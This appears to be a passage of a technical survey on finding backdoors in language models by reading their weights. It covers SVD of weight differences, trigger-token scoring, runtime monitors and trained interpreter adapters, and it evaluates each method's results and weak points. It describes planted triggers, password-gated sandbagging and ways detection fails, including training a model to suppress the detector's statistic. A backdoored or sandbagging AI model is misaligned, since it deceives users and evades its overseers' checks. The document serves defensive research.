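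Combining these methods wouldn't help much with a backdoor that violates all four assumptions. Suppose a random code makes a model write subtly insecure programs, and the code appeared in 1% of the training examples. The model would rarely leak the code or write it during a loop. BAIT would have no fixed response to reconstruct, and any collection of ordinary text would be unlikely to contain prompts resembling the code.

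## Reading the trigger directly from the weights

Even if a model never leaks its trigger, the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor had to change some weights to make the model respond to that trigger. Each layer of a language model receives a token as a vector $x$ and multiplies it by several weight matrices. If fine-tuning changed one of these matrices by $\Delta W$, the matrix's output for that token changes by $\Delta W x$. For a layer to react to the trigger "ledger" but not to other words, $\Delta W x$ should be large when $x$ represents "ledger" and small otherwise. An investigator who has the base model can therefore look for the tokens that the weight difference affects most, without running the suspect model.

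### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

Part $i$ takes the dot product of the input with an input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of an output direction $u_i$ to the result. The directions have length 1, and the input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions. A rank-1 matrix has only one part.

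Suppose a model represents each token with three numbers, and fine-tuning made this rank-1 change:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & 3.2 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 2.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The table compares it with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose vectors also have length 1.

| Token | Vector | Match with input direction | Size of $\Delta W x$ |
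|---|---|---|---|
| ledger | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| river | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| paper | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| seven | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The investigator would name "ledger". The output direction, (0.8, 0.6), shows what the change adds to the model's processing when the token appears, so it is more likely to reveal the backdoor's behaviour than its trigger.

Real weight differences have thousands of dimensions, but one direction often dominates. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports the stable ranks of the matrices in one LoRA adapter with a planted behaviour. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a rank-1 matrix has a stable rank of 1. Most of the adapter's matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. But a dominant direction needn't correspond to a trigger, because it also reflects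 everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

### Reading large models by hand

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three models based on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant describes how SVD led to the first large model's trigger. The entrant applied it to the weight differences and listed the tokens closest to the strongest input directions. In layers 3 to 5, tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out. Gemini, another language model, used the lists to suggest what the trigger might be. When the entrant then entered a small grid of Os and dots, the suspect model computed the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. Jane Street later confirmed that this was the planted trigger, according to *My attempt at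 Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three people had found the full trigger and behaviour, and nobody had fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

The same technique gave the entrant no answer for those two models and worked poorly on the warm-up model, which was trained to output the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. Most of the directions looked like noise. The word "point" appeared in the last few layers, but it is part of the response, "one point six one eight", not the trigger.

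A similar analysis misled another team. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists words about clean energy and the climate from layers 36 to 59 of the first model. The team found the theme coherent but couldn't connect it to any behaviour, and it has no obvious link to the Game of Life. In the first layer of all three models, the closest token was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Every chat prompt contains this marker, so its high rank doesn't help identify what triggers a particular backdoor. An investigator needs to see how tokens rank in models without a backdoor to tell which ones rank highly for ordinary reasons.

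### Khilar's statistic

Khilar builds this comparison into an automatic method. Its first step is to subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's weights. Write $\Delta W_M$ for the result in matrix $M$. Each token $k$ then gets a score at each layer $\ell$:

$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \lVert \Delta W_M \, x_\ell(k) \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is a group of matrices at that layer, and $x_\ell(k)$ is the vector that represents the token there. The score is the last column of the table above, averaged over the group. It uses every part of the SVD, since

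$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

so the investigator doesn't have to decide which directions to inspect.

The vectors $x_\ell(k)$ are the basis in which the method reads the weights. Each layer adds to a token's vector, so by layer 8 the initial embedding no longer describes what the matrices receive. Khilar places each token after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", runs the base model, and averages the vectors that reach each layer. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the investigator can reuse the vectors for every suspect with the same base model. In a test on 12 development models, eight of which had some early weights left untouched, the method with these vectors named an exact trigger token in 10 cases and the right word with different capitalization in the other two. With vectors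 for the token alone, it named an exact trigger token in 7 cases.

**The null comparison.** Some tokens score highly in every fine-tune because of how the base model represents them. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes at least five clean fine-tunes, computes the scores for the difference between every pair, and records each token's mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and standard deviation $\delta_\ell(k)$. The final score is

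$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{s_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{\delta_\ell(k)}$$

with a minimum value for $\delta_\ell(k)$, so that a token which hardly varies can't win on a tiny change. In three development models where Khilar tried both versions, the method found a trigger token every time with this step and never without it. The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the suspect's task.

The method reads only the matrices that receive a token's vector directly, which are the query, key and value matrices of the attention block and the input matrices of the feed-forward block. It scores each token separately on these two groups at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, giving ten $z$ scores per token. It keeps the highest of the ten, because the trigger may have left a trace in only one group at one layer. The method then returns the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. For the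 trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

### What the method recovered

Khilar fixed the procedure before building the final test phrases. Each success in the table is an exact trigger token in first place.

| Base model | Ordinary backdoors recovered |
|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (reported separately) | 6 of 6 |

Khilar's headline result of 14 out of 14 models excludes the Qwen models because they learned the underlying task badly. Even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of questions correctly. The 14 models contain six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained two or three models with each one.

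These results are far beyond chance for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They come from models with different architectures whose embeddings were frozen during fine-tuning, so comparing embeddings, which helped the winners of the 2024 jailbreak competition, would have found nothing.

The misses came from models whose early layers the attacker had left unchanged. When layers 0 to 5 were unchanged, the method recovered 12 of 14 triggers. The trigger in both failures was "Pelican dossier", and the near miss "folder" comes from one of its honest decoys, "Pelican folder:".

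The decoys don't fully rule out a simpler explanation for the successes. The trigger and five decoys appeared equally often in each model's training data, but two decoys shared the trigger's first word and two shared its second. The trigger's words, "quartz" and "ledger", therefore each appeared three times as often as words found only in a decoy, such as "tally". A method that picked the most common unusual word would also have named the trigger.

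One of Khilar's development tests suggests that the raw score reflects more than how often a word appeared in training. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the score ranked "protocol" between first and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in a clean model from an unrelated task. So frequent exposure to the word raised its rank a great deal, and training the model to misbehave raised it further. Petrowitsch and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference between their backdoored models and similar controls.

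The test phrase "Quartz ledger" combines words from two development phrases, "Quartz lantern" and "Violet ledger", despite Khilar's claim that the two sets share no words. The overlap matters less than it would for a trained interpreter, because the method does not learn from earlier triggers.

A single token is only part of a trigger. Khilar expects an investigator to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions, but nothing obvious comes before "ledger". The ranking may also contain the rest, since in some development models two pieces of the trigger ranked first and second.

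Recovering even one token of the trigger can be enough to block the backdoor. On six development triggers, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, and the model's accuracy stayed at 88%. Editing the weights to ignore the token instead cut the success rate to 10% and slightly lowered accuracy.

The weights that reveal the trigger are not necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, extra training had destroyed the backdoor, yet its trigger still ranked first. An investigator therefore has to run the suspect model to learn whether a recovered token does anything, which carries the risk that reading the weights was meant to avoid.

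The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all the backdoors make small models agree with wrong answers about capital cities. The models in the main tests have at most about half a billion parameters. Khilar also tried the raw score on a model with 1.5 billion, where "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th. That isn't strong evidence against the full method, because the raw score also failed on GPT-2-medium, where the standardised score succeeded.

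### Which weights a defender should read

Khilar tried three rules for looking first at the layers that changed most in the suspect model, and advises against all of them. Whoever trains the model controls how much each layer changes and can steer the investigator away from the evidence.

The first rule chose the earliest layers with any change. The second dropped groups of matrices that had changed much less than in clean fine-tunes. This second rule can fail even without an attacker. When Khilar trained models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, every group fell below the threshold and the rule left nothing to read. Khilar set the threshold from the smallest change seen in any clean model, so adding more clean models can only lower it.

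The third rule compared each group with the typical change in the same suspect model. It recovered every trigger in the test that the second rule failed, though by a margin of only 4%. Khilar predicts its failure by extrapolation, so the results don't support counting it among the broken rules, as Khilar's abstract does.

Khilar's final rule reads a fixed range of layers, 0 to 8, and skips only unchanged matrices. If nothing in that range has changed, it reads the earliest layers that have. Even this rule is not fully independent of the tests, because Khilar chose the range after seeing where the signal appeared when an attacker left layers 0 to 5 unchanged.

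Scanning more layers doesn't solve the problem. In one model with a deeper backdoor, scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but scanning layers 0 to 20 missed it because random variation elsewhere produced higher scores. Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest score a clean model produced in the same place, but this reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, because the places with the most random variation also held the strongest signal.

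The method still worked against several simple attempts to evade it, but it failed when the attacker trained the model to suppress the statistic it relies on. This training did not make the backdoor less effective.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses SVD to monitor a model in use. For the output matrices of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, the method keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each weight difference, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. It records the highest and lowest values from normal traffic and flags any input that produces a value outside this range.

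False alarms become rarer as more inputs are processed. If $n$ ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest has about a 1 in $n$ chance of setting any particular record. Each of the $t$ directions has two records, a highest and a lowest value, so the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$.

The monitor needs no examples of the trigger. In one backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan tried to separate triggered prompts from others by finding the directions in which activations varied most. This worked when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction taken from the weight difference cleanly separated triggered prompts from the others.

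The tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type. The monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. It wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 1.04% of the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, and at most 0.39% of prompts from MMLU, a set of exam questions. Detection was weakest for some backdoors planted by fine-tuning all the weights. For the five models from the 2024 jailbreak competition, the monitor detected 99.8% of triggered conversations on average.

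Stopping the backdoor before the model starts to reply is harder. Using only the prompt, the monitor flagged as few as 27% of triggered inputs in one LoRA model. Zhong and Raghunathan think the rate was low because the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. The monitor did much better when they used different trigger words.

This kind of detection is easier than trigger recovery because the attacker supplies the trigger. The monitor only has to flag an unusual input, while an investigator trying to identify the trigger beforehand has to find it among all possible inputs. Until someone uses the trigger, the monitor can't reveal what it is or whether there is one. Afterwards, the flagged prompt contains the trigger, but someone still has to work out which part is the trigger. The first use also widens the normal range, so a second use may go undetected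 unless the operator excludes flagged inputs from that range.

Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge another limitation in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*. Their method assumes SVD finds the right directions and can't handle superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A backdoor that shares its directions with ordinary features would be harder to separate from normal traffic.

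### Classifiers that give only a verdict

Trained interpreters such as *LoRAcles* also take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them in words, but a simpler kind of weight reader reports only whether an adapter is poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built one from 20 numbers. They took an adapter's changes to four attention matrices at layer 21 and calculated five statistics for each:

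- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

They expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in fewer directions, because it links a simple trigger to a simple response. If four singular values are equal, the largest has a 25% share and the entropy is 1.39. If only one of them is above zero, its share is 100% and the entropy is 0.

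For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the statistics into a probability. Each regression then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones.

The classifier's 100% accuracy comes from a narrow test, in which the new adapters had the same two kinds of trigger (the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same poisoning rates as the adapters it was trained on. The test also included only 50 clean adapters per family, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 6%. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, so even a rate of 1% would produce thousands of false alarms.

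The statistics also provide little information about the trigger. In the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest output direction of one matrix into tokens. With 5% poisoning, words related to "HACKED", the planted response, ranked around fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, they were usually missing from the top 20. Even when this method works, it reveals the planted behaviour rather than the trigger.

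Lelle found that such detectors may not transfer to other models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter security filter, one statistic, which measures how much the size of the change varies across the adapter's matrices, perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. In a seven-billion-parameter version of the same model, its area under the curve fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. An investigator can read the rank from the adapter's files and adjust for it, but would need new clean and poisoned examples to recalibrate the detector for each base model, whereas Khilar's method needs only clean ones.

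## Training a model to report on other models' backdoors

Khilar's method returns a single token, and a classifier of adapter weights indicates only whether a backdoor is present. A trained interpreter answers questions in words, so in principle it could describe both what a backdoor does and what triggers it. Developers plant known behaviours in many copies of one base model, train the interpreter to describe them, and then apply it to a fine-tuned model that wasn't in its training set. Several groups have built interpreters this way, but they mostly train and score them on describing the behaviour, and much less on identifying the trigger.

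### The shared recipe

Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be fine-tunes of the same base model. For each one, the developers write a question $q_i$, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the correct answer $y_i$. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method of Goel and colleagues, the interpreter is a LoRA adapter $A$ that they add to each fine-tune in turn. Training adjusts $A$ to minimise

$$L(A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(M_i \oplus A,\, q_i,\, y_i), \qquad \ell(M, q, y) = -\sum_t \log p_M(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

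where $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tune with the adapter added, and $\ell$ measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, token by token. Suppose the answer is "Harry Potter" and each word is one token. If the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.92. If it gives both a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. The fine-tunes themselves stay frozen, and one adapter has to work for all of them.

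The adapter doesn't receive the weight difference as data. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input $x$ by $W$, the combined model computes

$$(W + \Delta W_i + BA)\,x = Wx + \Delta W_i\, x + BAx$$

with $\Delta W_i$ for the weight difference and $BA$ for the interpreter. So the weight difference influences the answer only by changing the activations while the model processes the question, and the adapter learns to turn those changes into a description. Goel and colleagues chose this design because a model can already make use of a weight difference that someone adds to it, which removes the need for a separate encoder. The order of addition doesn't matter. One can say that the adapter makes the suspect describe itself, or that it turns the base model into an interpreter to which the investigator adds the suspect's weight difference. Either way, the investigator has to run the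 suspect's weights.

### Naming a hidden topic

To generate their training set, Goel and colleagues had a language model list 100 categories and about 100 topics in each, removed duplicates, and drew 4,760 topics from the remaining 7,930. For each topic, they made a rank-1 fine-tune like the NBA model, with a random SEP code as the trigger. They trained a rank-16 interpreter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes and held out 100, on topics including Lady Gaga, Pac-Man and the Paris Agreement. On Qwen3-4B, each fine-tune took about 29 seconds on one GPU and cost less than two cents, so the whole training set cost about $75, excluding the cost of the fine-tuning text.

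Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. "Artistic Expression" got a 4 for a model trained on art exhibitions, and "Looping" got a 2 for one trained on the Möbius strip. For comparison, Goel and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model the same question without the interpreter. They also asked it 20 ordinary questions, with and without the trigger, and had a language model guess the topic from the replies. The table gives the average scores.

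| Base model | Direct question | 20 questions | 20 questions with the trigger | Interpreter, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |

On the three larger models, the interpreter did about as well without the trigger as questioning did with it, but it needed many training examples to do so. On Qwen3-4B, its average score was 3.24 with 72 training fine-tunes, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165. Quadrupling the number again to 4,660 added almost nothing to the score.

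An investigator's task would be harder than this test. The question assumes that the model has one hidden topic, as all 4,660 training models did, so the adapter saw no examples where the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. The adapter also had to name only the topic, not the trigger. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to give the trigger code instead, it did no better than guessing.

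### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the same loss but used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a more varied training set. They call the result an introspection adapter. For each fine-tune, they wrote 100 questions instead of one, including "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" The answers are first-person sentences.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
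| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured malign behaviours | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractors |
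| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

Some of the 100 backdoors have semantic triggers, such as a request to fix spelling. Others have string triggers, such as a message that starts with "Hello!" or contains "straw_berry_jam_1010". Shenoy and colleagues also count "an unrelated statement about animals" as a surface pattern, but it is a semantic trigger in the sense used here because many wordings could express it.

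Each backdoored model was trained on 1,500 to 2,000 examples of the triggered behaviour and 1,000 examples of ordinary behaviour. Every ordinary example contained a wrong trigger. Half had a surface pattern that no backdoor used, and the other half had triggers from ten other backdoors. The wrong triggers serve the same purpose as the wrong codes in the NBA model's training. They are also one of several controls intended to stop the interpreter from relying on incidental features of the training data.

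Some models outside the backdoor category have triggers too. The sandbagging models answer one subject wrongly unless the prompt contains the right password, and their training included fake passwords. Twenty of the 56 obscured malign behaviours appear only on certain tasks. So the interpreter's training included well over 100 models whose behaviour depended on the prompt.

### Training against invented reports

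An interpreter that has learned what a plausible report looks like can produce one for a model that doesn't behave that way. To reduce such inventions, Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They set aside 10% of the behaviours, trained the adapter on the rest with the ordinary loss, and collected its reports on the models they had set aside. A language model scored each report from 1 to 10 against the true description. In each pair, the better report $y^+$ had to score at least 7, and the worse one $y^-$ had to score at least two points less. In its standard form, the loss for a pair is

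$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log s\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \right)$$

where $p_A$ is the probability under the adapter in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts, and $s$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better report becomes likelier relative to the worse one.

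One planted behaviour was to add a caution label to every sentence, listing hazards and protective gear. Under the scoring instructions, a report that the model includes a precaution about protective gear scores 8, and one that it talks about wearing steel-toed boots on building sites scores 6. Those two reports would make a valid pair. Shenoy and colleagues also added the true description with a score of 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours with a score of 1.

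This stage improved accuracy, but the adapter still had a high false positive rate. It tended to report the training behaviours in models that had none of them, and many of its reports on the unmodified base model were false in this way. As with Goel and colleagues' interpreter, every training model had a planted behaviour, so the adapter was never trained on a case where the right answer was that nothing was unusual.

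The reports can include invented triggers. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two sandbagging models from another team, the resulting reports often described a model that would answer some type of question wrongly without a password. The question topics and the form of the trigger came from the adapter's training data. An investigator who took such a report literally would look for a password that may not exist.

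### A correct report needn't name the trigger

The training descriptions can include the trigger. For the spelling backdoor, the adapter learned to output "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The adapter therefore had some training in naming semantic triggers, unlike Goel and colleagues' topic interpreter.

The scores don't show whether the model learned to report triggers. For the main accuracy figures, a judge model decided whether a report identified the "same specific type of behavior or concern" as the true description. The judge's instructions, which Shenoy and colleagues print in an appendix, say to accept reports that differ in detail. In one example, the true behaviour is to withhold information from users who might harm animals, and the report says that the model brings up animal welfare on every possible subject. The instructions count this report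 as correct, although it replaces a specific condition with a claim that the behaviour always appears. By the same standard, "I introduce spelling errors" would probably pass for the spelling backdoor, even if the report didn't say when the errors appear.

The scoring for the preference stage rewards detail slightly more. A report that gets the general behaviour right but misses something important earns a 7, while a full description earns a 10. A report that omits the trigger could therefore still be the better answer in a pair, but it would lose to the full description.

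The accuracy figures also combine backdoors with other behaviours. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on five categories, including backdoors, described 77.3% of held-out behaviours correctly, compared with 37.7% on the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Without an adapter, models of every size described fewer than 10% correctly. Most of the behaviours in those five categories appear without a trigger, so an adapter could score well overall while doing badly on backdoors.

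Yes-or-no questions might be more useful for finding triggers. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter partly on such questions, such as whether the model has a particular behaviour. The adapter then answered more than 90% of questions about a proposed behaviour correctly. An investigator with a list of possible triggers could ask such an adapter about each one. But that accuracy was measured on whole descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the adapter would reject a description that pairs the right behaviour with the wrong trigger.

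### What the adapter adds

Shenoy and colleagues think the fine-tuned model already represents its planted behaviour in a form close to words, and that the adapter mostly brings this out. They tested how small an adapter could be and still work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter at a single layer reached 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Even adding the same vector to the layer 20 activations for every input made correct reports 2.4 times as common as with no adapter.

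They also applied the logit lens to the model that adds caution labels. This technique shows which tokens the activations at each layer would predict if the model stopped there. Without an adapter, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last ones, and the model's report didn't include them. With a small adapter at layer 20, the words persisted to the final layer and appeared in the report.

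This shows that a model can represent its own behaviour internally and still not report it when asked. The behaviour had no trigger, so the evidence doesn't show that a model represents its trigger in the same way.

### Turning an adapter into tokens

In *LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper, the interpreter is a separate copy of the base model that receives the suspect's weight changes as input, so nobody has to run the suspect. The model card for one released version, *LoRAcle*, gives the full procedure. This version reads fine-tunes of Qwen3-Coder-30B, but the paper's interpreters are for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, so some details may differ.

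The encoding builds on the singular value decomposition from the previous section:

1. **Choose the matrices.** In each of the model's 48 layers, take the changes to seven kinds of weight matrix. Five of them (the query, key, value, gate and up matrices) read from the residual stream. The other two (the attention output and down matrices) write to it.
2. **Find the directions.** For a matrix that reads, compute $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$. Its eigenvectors are the input directions of $\Delta W$, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the singular values. For a matrix that writes, use $\Delta W \Delta W^\top$, which gives the output directions.
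3. **Keep the strongest 16.** Multiply each direction by its singular value. This gives $16 \times 48 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ vectors, each with 2,048 numbers. The card calls them direction tokens.
4. **Prepare a prompt.** Write a sentence explaining that the following block encodes a weight update, then 5,376 question marks as placeholders. The strongest direction from every matrix comes first, then all the second strongest, and so on.
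5. **Insert the directions.** Run the interpreter on the prompt. At the output of layer 1, add one direction to the activations at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the direction token. The question follows the placeholders, and the interpreter generates its answer as usual.

For example, the small matrix from the previous section had one part, with singular value 5 and input direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If it were a matrix that reads, its direction token would be (3, 4, 0). Step 5 divides this by its length, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) again. If the activation vector at the placeholder has length 10, the interpreter adds (6, 8, 0) to it.

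So step 5 removes the singular values that step 3 put in. A direction's position in the prompt still shows that it was the strongest in its matrix, but the prompt no longer shows how much fine-tuning changed that matrix. The size of the change could matter for finding a backdoor, since statistical detectors look for large changes in unusual places, among other signs.

Five of the seven kinds of direction describe what fine-tuning trained a layer to respond to, and Khilar found trigger tokens in directions like these. The interpreter therefore receives information that could identify a trigger. But each token it receives keeps only one side of the matrix it came from. For a matrix that reads a layer's input, the token records which input the layer detects but not what the matrix does in response.

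The encoding also loses some directions. Qwen3-Coder-30B divides the feed-forward part of each layer into 128 experts, eight of which process each token. The procedure combines the changes to all the experts, then keeps only the strongest 16 directions. Rank-16 adapters on every expert could produce as many as 2,048 directions, so a weak trigger detector in one expert might be dropped.

### Training on documents instead of planted behaviours

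A team can make only so many models for training an interpreter if it has to invent and describe a new behaviour for each one. *LoRAcles* avoids this by training each adapter on a small set of ordinary documents, and the interpreter on questions about those documents. For example, an adapter trained on advice for people with asthma is paired with a question about what the model learned and an answer summarising the advice. The paper calls this self-supervised because the documents determine the answers. *LoRAcles* used up to 100,000 adapters to train its interpreters, compared with 4,660 for Goel and colleagues. Performance improved smoothly as the number of adapters grew, though the paper says the method may need refinement to scale further.

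The released version used about 13,400 adapters, each trained for only 16 steps. To check that the interpreter was using the weights, the developers measured its loss on the correct answers for 181 held-out adapters. The average loss was 1.80 with an adapter's own direction tokens, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with a different adapter's tokens. The difference of 0.69 between the first two means that the interpreter typically gave each token of the correct answer about twice the probability with the adapter's own tokens as with random vectors. A different adapter's tokens produced a higher loss than random vectors because they led the interpreter to describe the wrong documents.

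According to *LoRAcles*, these interpreters are the first tool to achieve "non-trivial performance" at putting semantic triggers into words. This claim is modest because an interpreter can be well above chance and still be wrong about most triggers. The claim covers only semantic triggers, so it doesn't conflict with Goel and colleagues' failure to recover arbitrary codes. In a blind test, andrq and colleagues had already found a semantic trigger, but a person had to work it out from a list of feature labels. An interpreter that states the trigger would remove this step.

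Training on documents may suit semantic triggers well. An interpreter that has learned to name the subjects a weight difference concerns could name "requests to fix spelling" in the same way. But this training could also produce false triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models had learned to detect a phrase that had no effect on their answers, and an interpreter might report such a phrase because it was in the training data. Telling these phrases apart from real triggers would require controls like theirs.

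According to the paper, the interpreters are prone to hallucination and describe only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. This is a serious limitation for finding backdoors. In the tests so far, the fine-tuning mainly planted the behaviour, but an attacker could hide a few poisoned examples in a large and otherwise useful training set. The most salient change would then be what the model learned from the useful examples.

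The *LoRAcle* card describes a related weakness. The interpreter reliably recovers the subject, facts and tone of the documents, but it can attach a fact to the wrong name. Reporting a backdoor similarly requires linking a condition to the right behaviour. If a model has several planted behaviours, an interpreter could mention both spelling requests and deliberate errors but match the spelling requests to a different behaviour.

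### Making more training models by averaging

Interpreters can memorise the models they train on. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) trained an introspection adapter on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' models. The training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, by which time the adapter had trained on each model about 18 times. Its accuracy on new models peaked at about that point and then declined slightly.

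Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\, \theta_i + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_j$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights of two fine-tunes and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This works because fine-tunes of the same base model usually blend when someone averages them, so the result shows some of both behaviours. The 520 models make about 135,000 pairs, and none of them needs any further fine-tuning. For the correct answer, Boëlle and colleagues either have a language model merge the two descriptions, or use both descriptions and weight their losses by $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$.

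In tests using Gemma 3 1B and backdoors like those of Goel and colleagues, averaging improved the topic scores slightly when the test models were rank-1 adapters like the training models, and more when their rank differed. Averaging also raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on AuditBench, a set of models trained to hide their behaviours.

These gains are in describing behaviours, because the scoring again ignored the triggers. It is also unclear how averaging affects a trigger. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the merged model contains half of each weight difference, which may be too little for it to respond reliably to either code. The model could still lean towards both topics, so the description would be roughly right even if neither trigger worked. Researchers would need to check that the merged backdoors still respond to their triggers before using averaged models to teach an interpreter about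 triggers. Boëlle and colleagues also point out that averaging only recombines behaviours already in the training set.

### Reading raw weights without a base model

All the interpreters so far need a weight difference or an adapter. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read a network's complete weights without a base model for comparison. The networks are tiny, with one layer and about 2,000 weights, and they classify four-token sequences into ten classes. Each row of a weight matrix becomes one input token, labeled with the matrix it came from.

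Kabra and colleagues trained the reader on about 4,400 networks with deliberate but harmless abnormalities, such as dead neurons, noisy weights and unusually strong attention weights. The reader learned to answer 17 fixed questions, including whether the weights suggest a shortcut that depends on a specific input. Thirteen of the answers form an anomaly score. Although the training set contained no networks that the researchers call backdoored, the score separated backdoored networks from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.93 for the simplest attack and 0.81 for a mixture of four.

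The claim that the backdoors were unfamiliar is somewhat overstated. In one of the harmless abnormalities, a particular token leads to a particular class wherever it appears, which is close to a backdoor with a one-token trigger. The false positive rate is also high. The reader flagged a fifth of the clean networks at the threshold where it caught 94% of those with the simplest attack.

The reader had no way to name a trigger. None of the 17 questions is about which token activates the shortcut, and Kabra and colleagues didn't give the reader the embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each of the 1,000 tokens. Without that table, the reader might detect that the weights respond strongly to some direction, but it can't identify which token corresponds to that direction.

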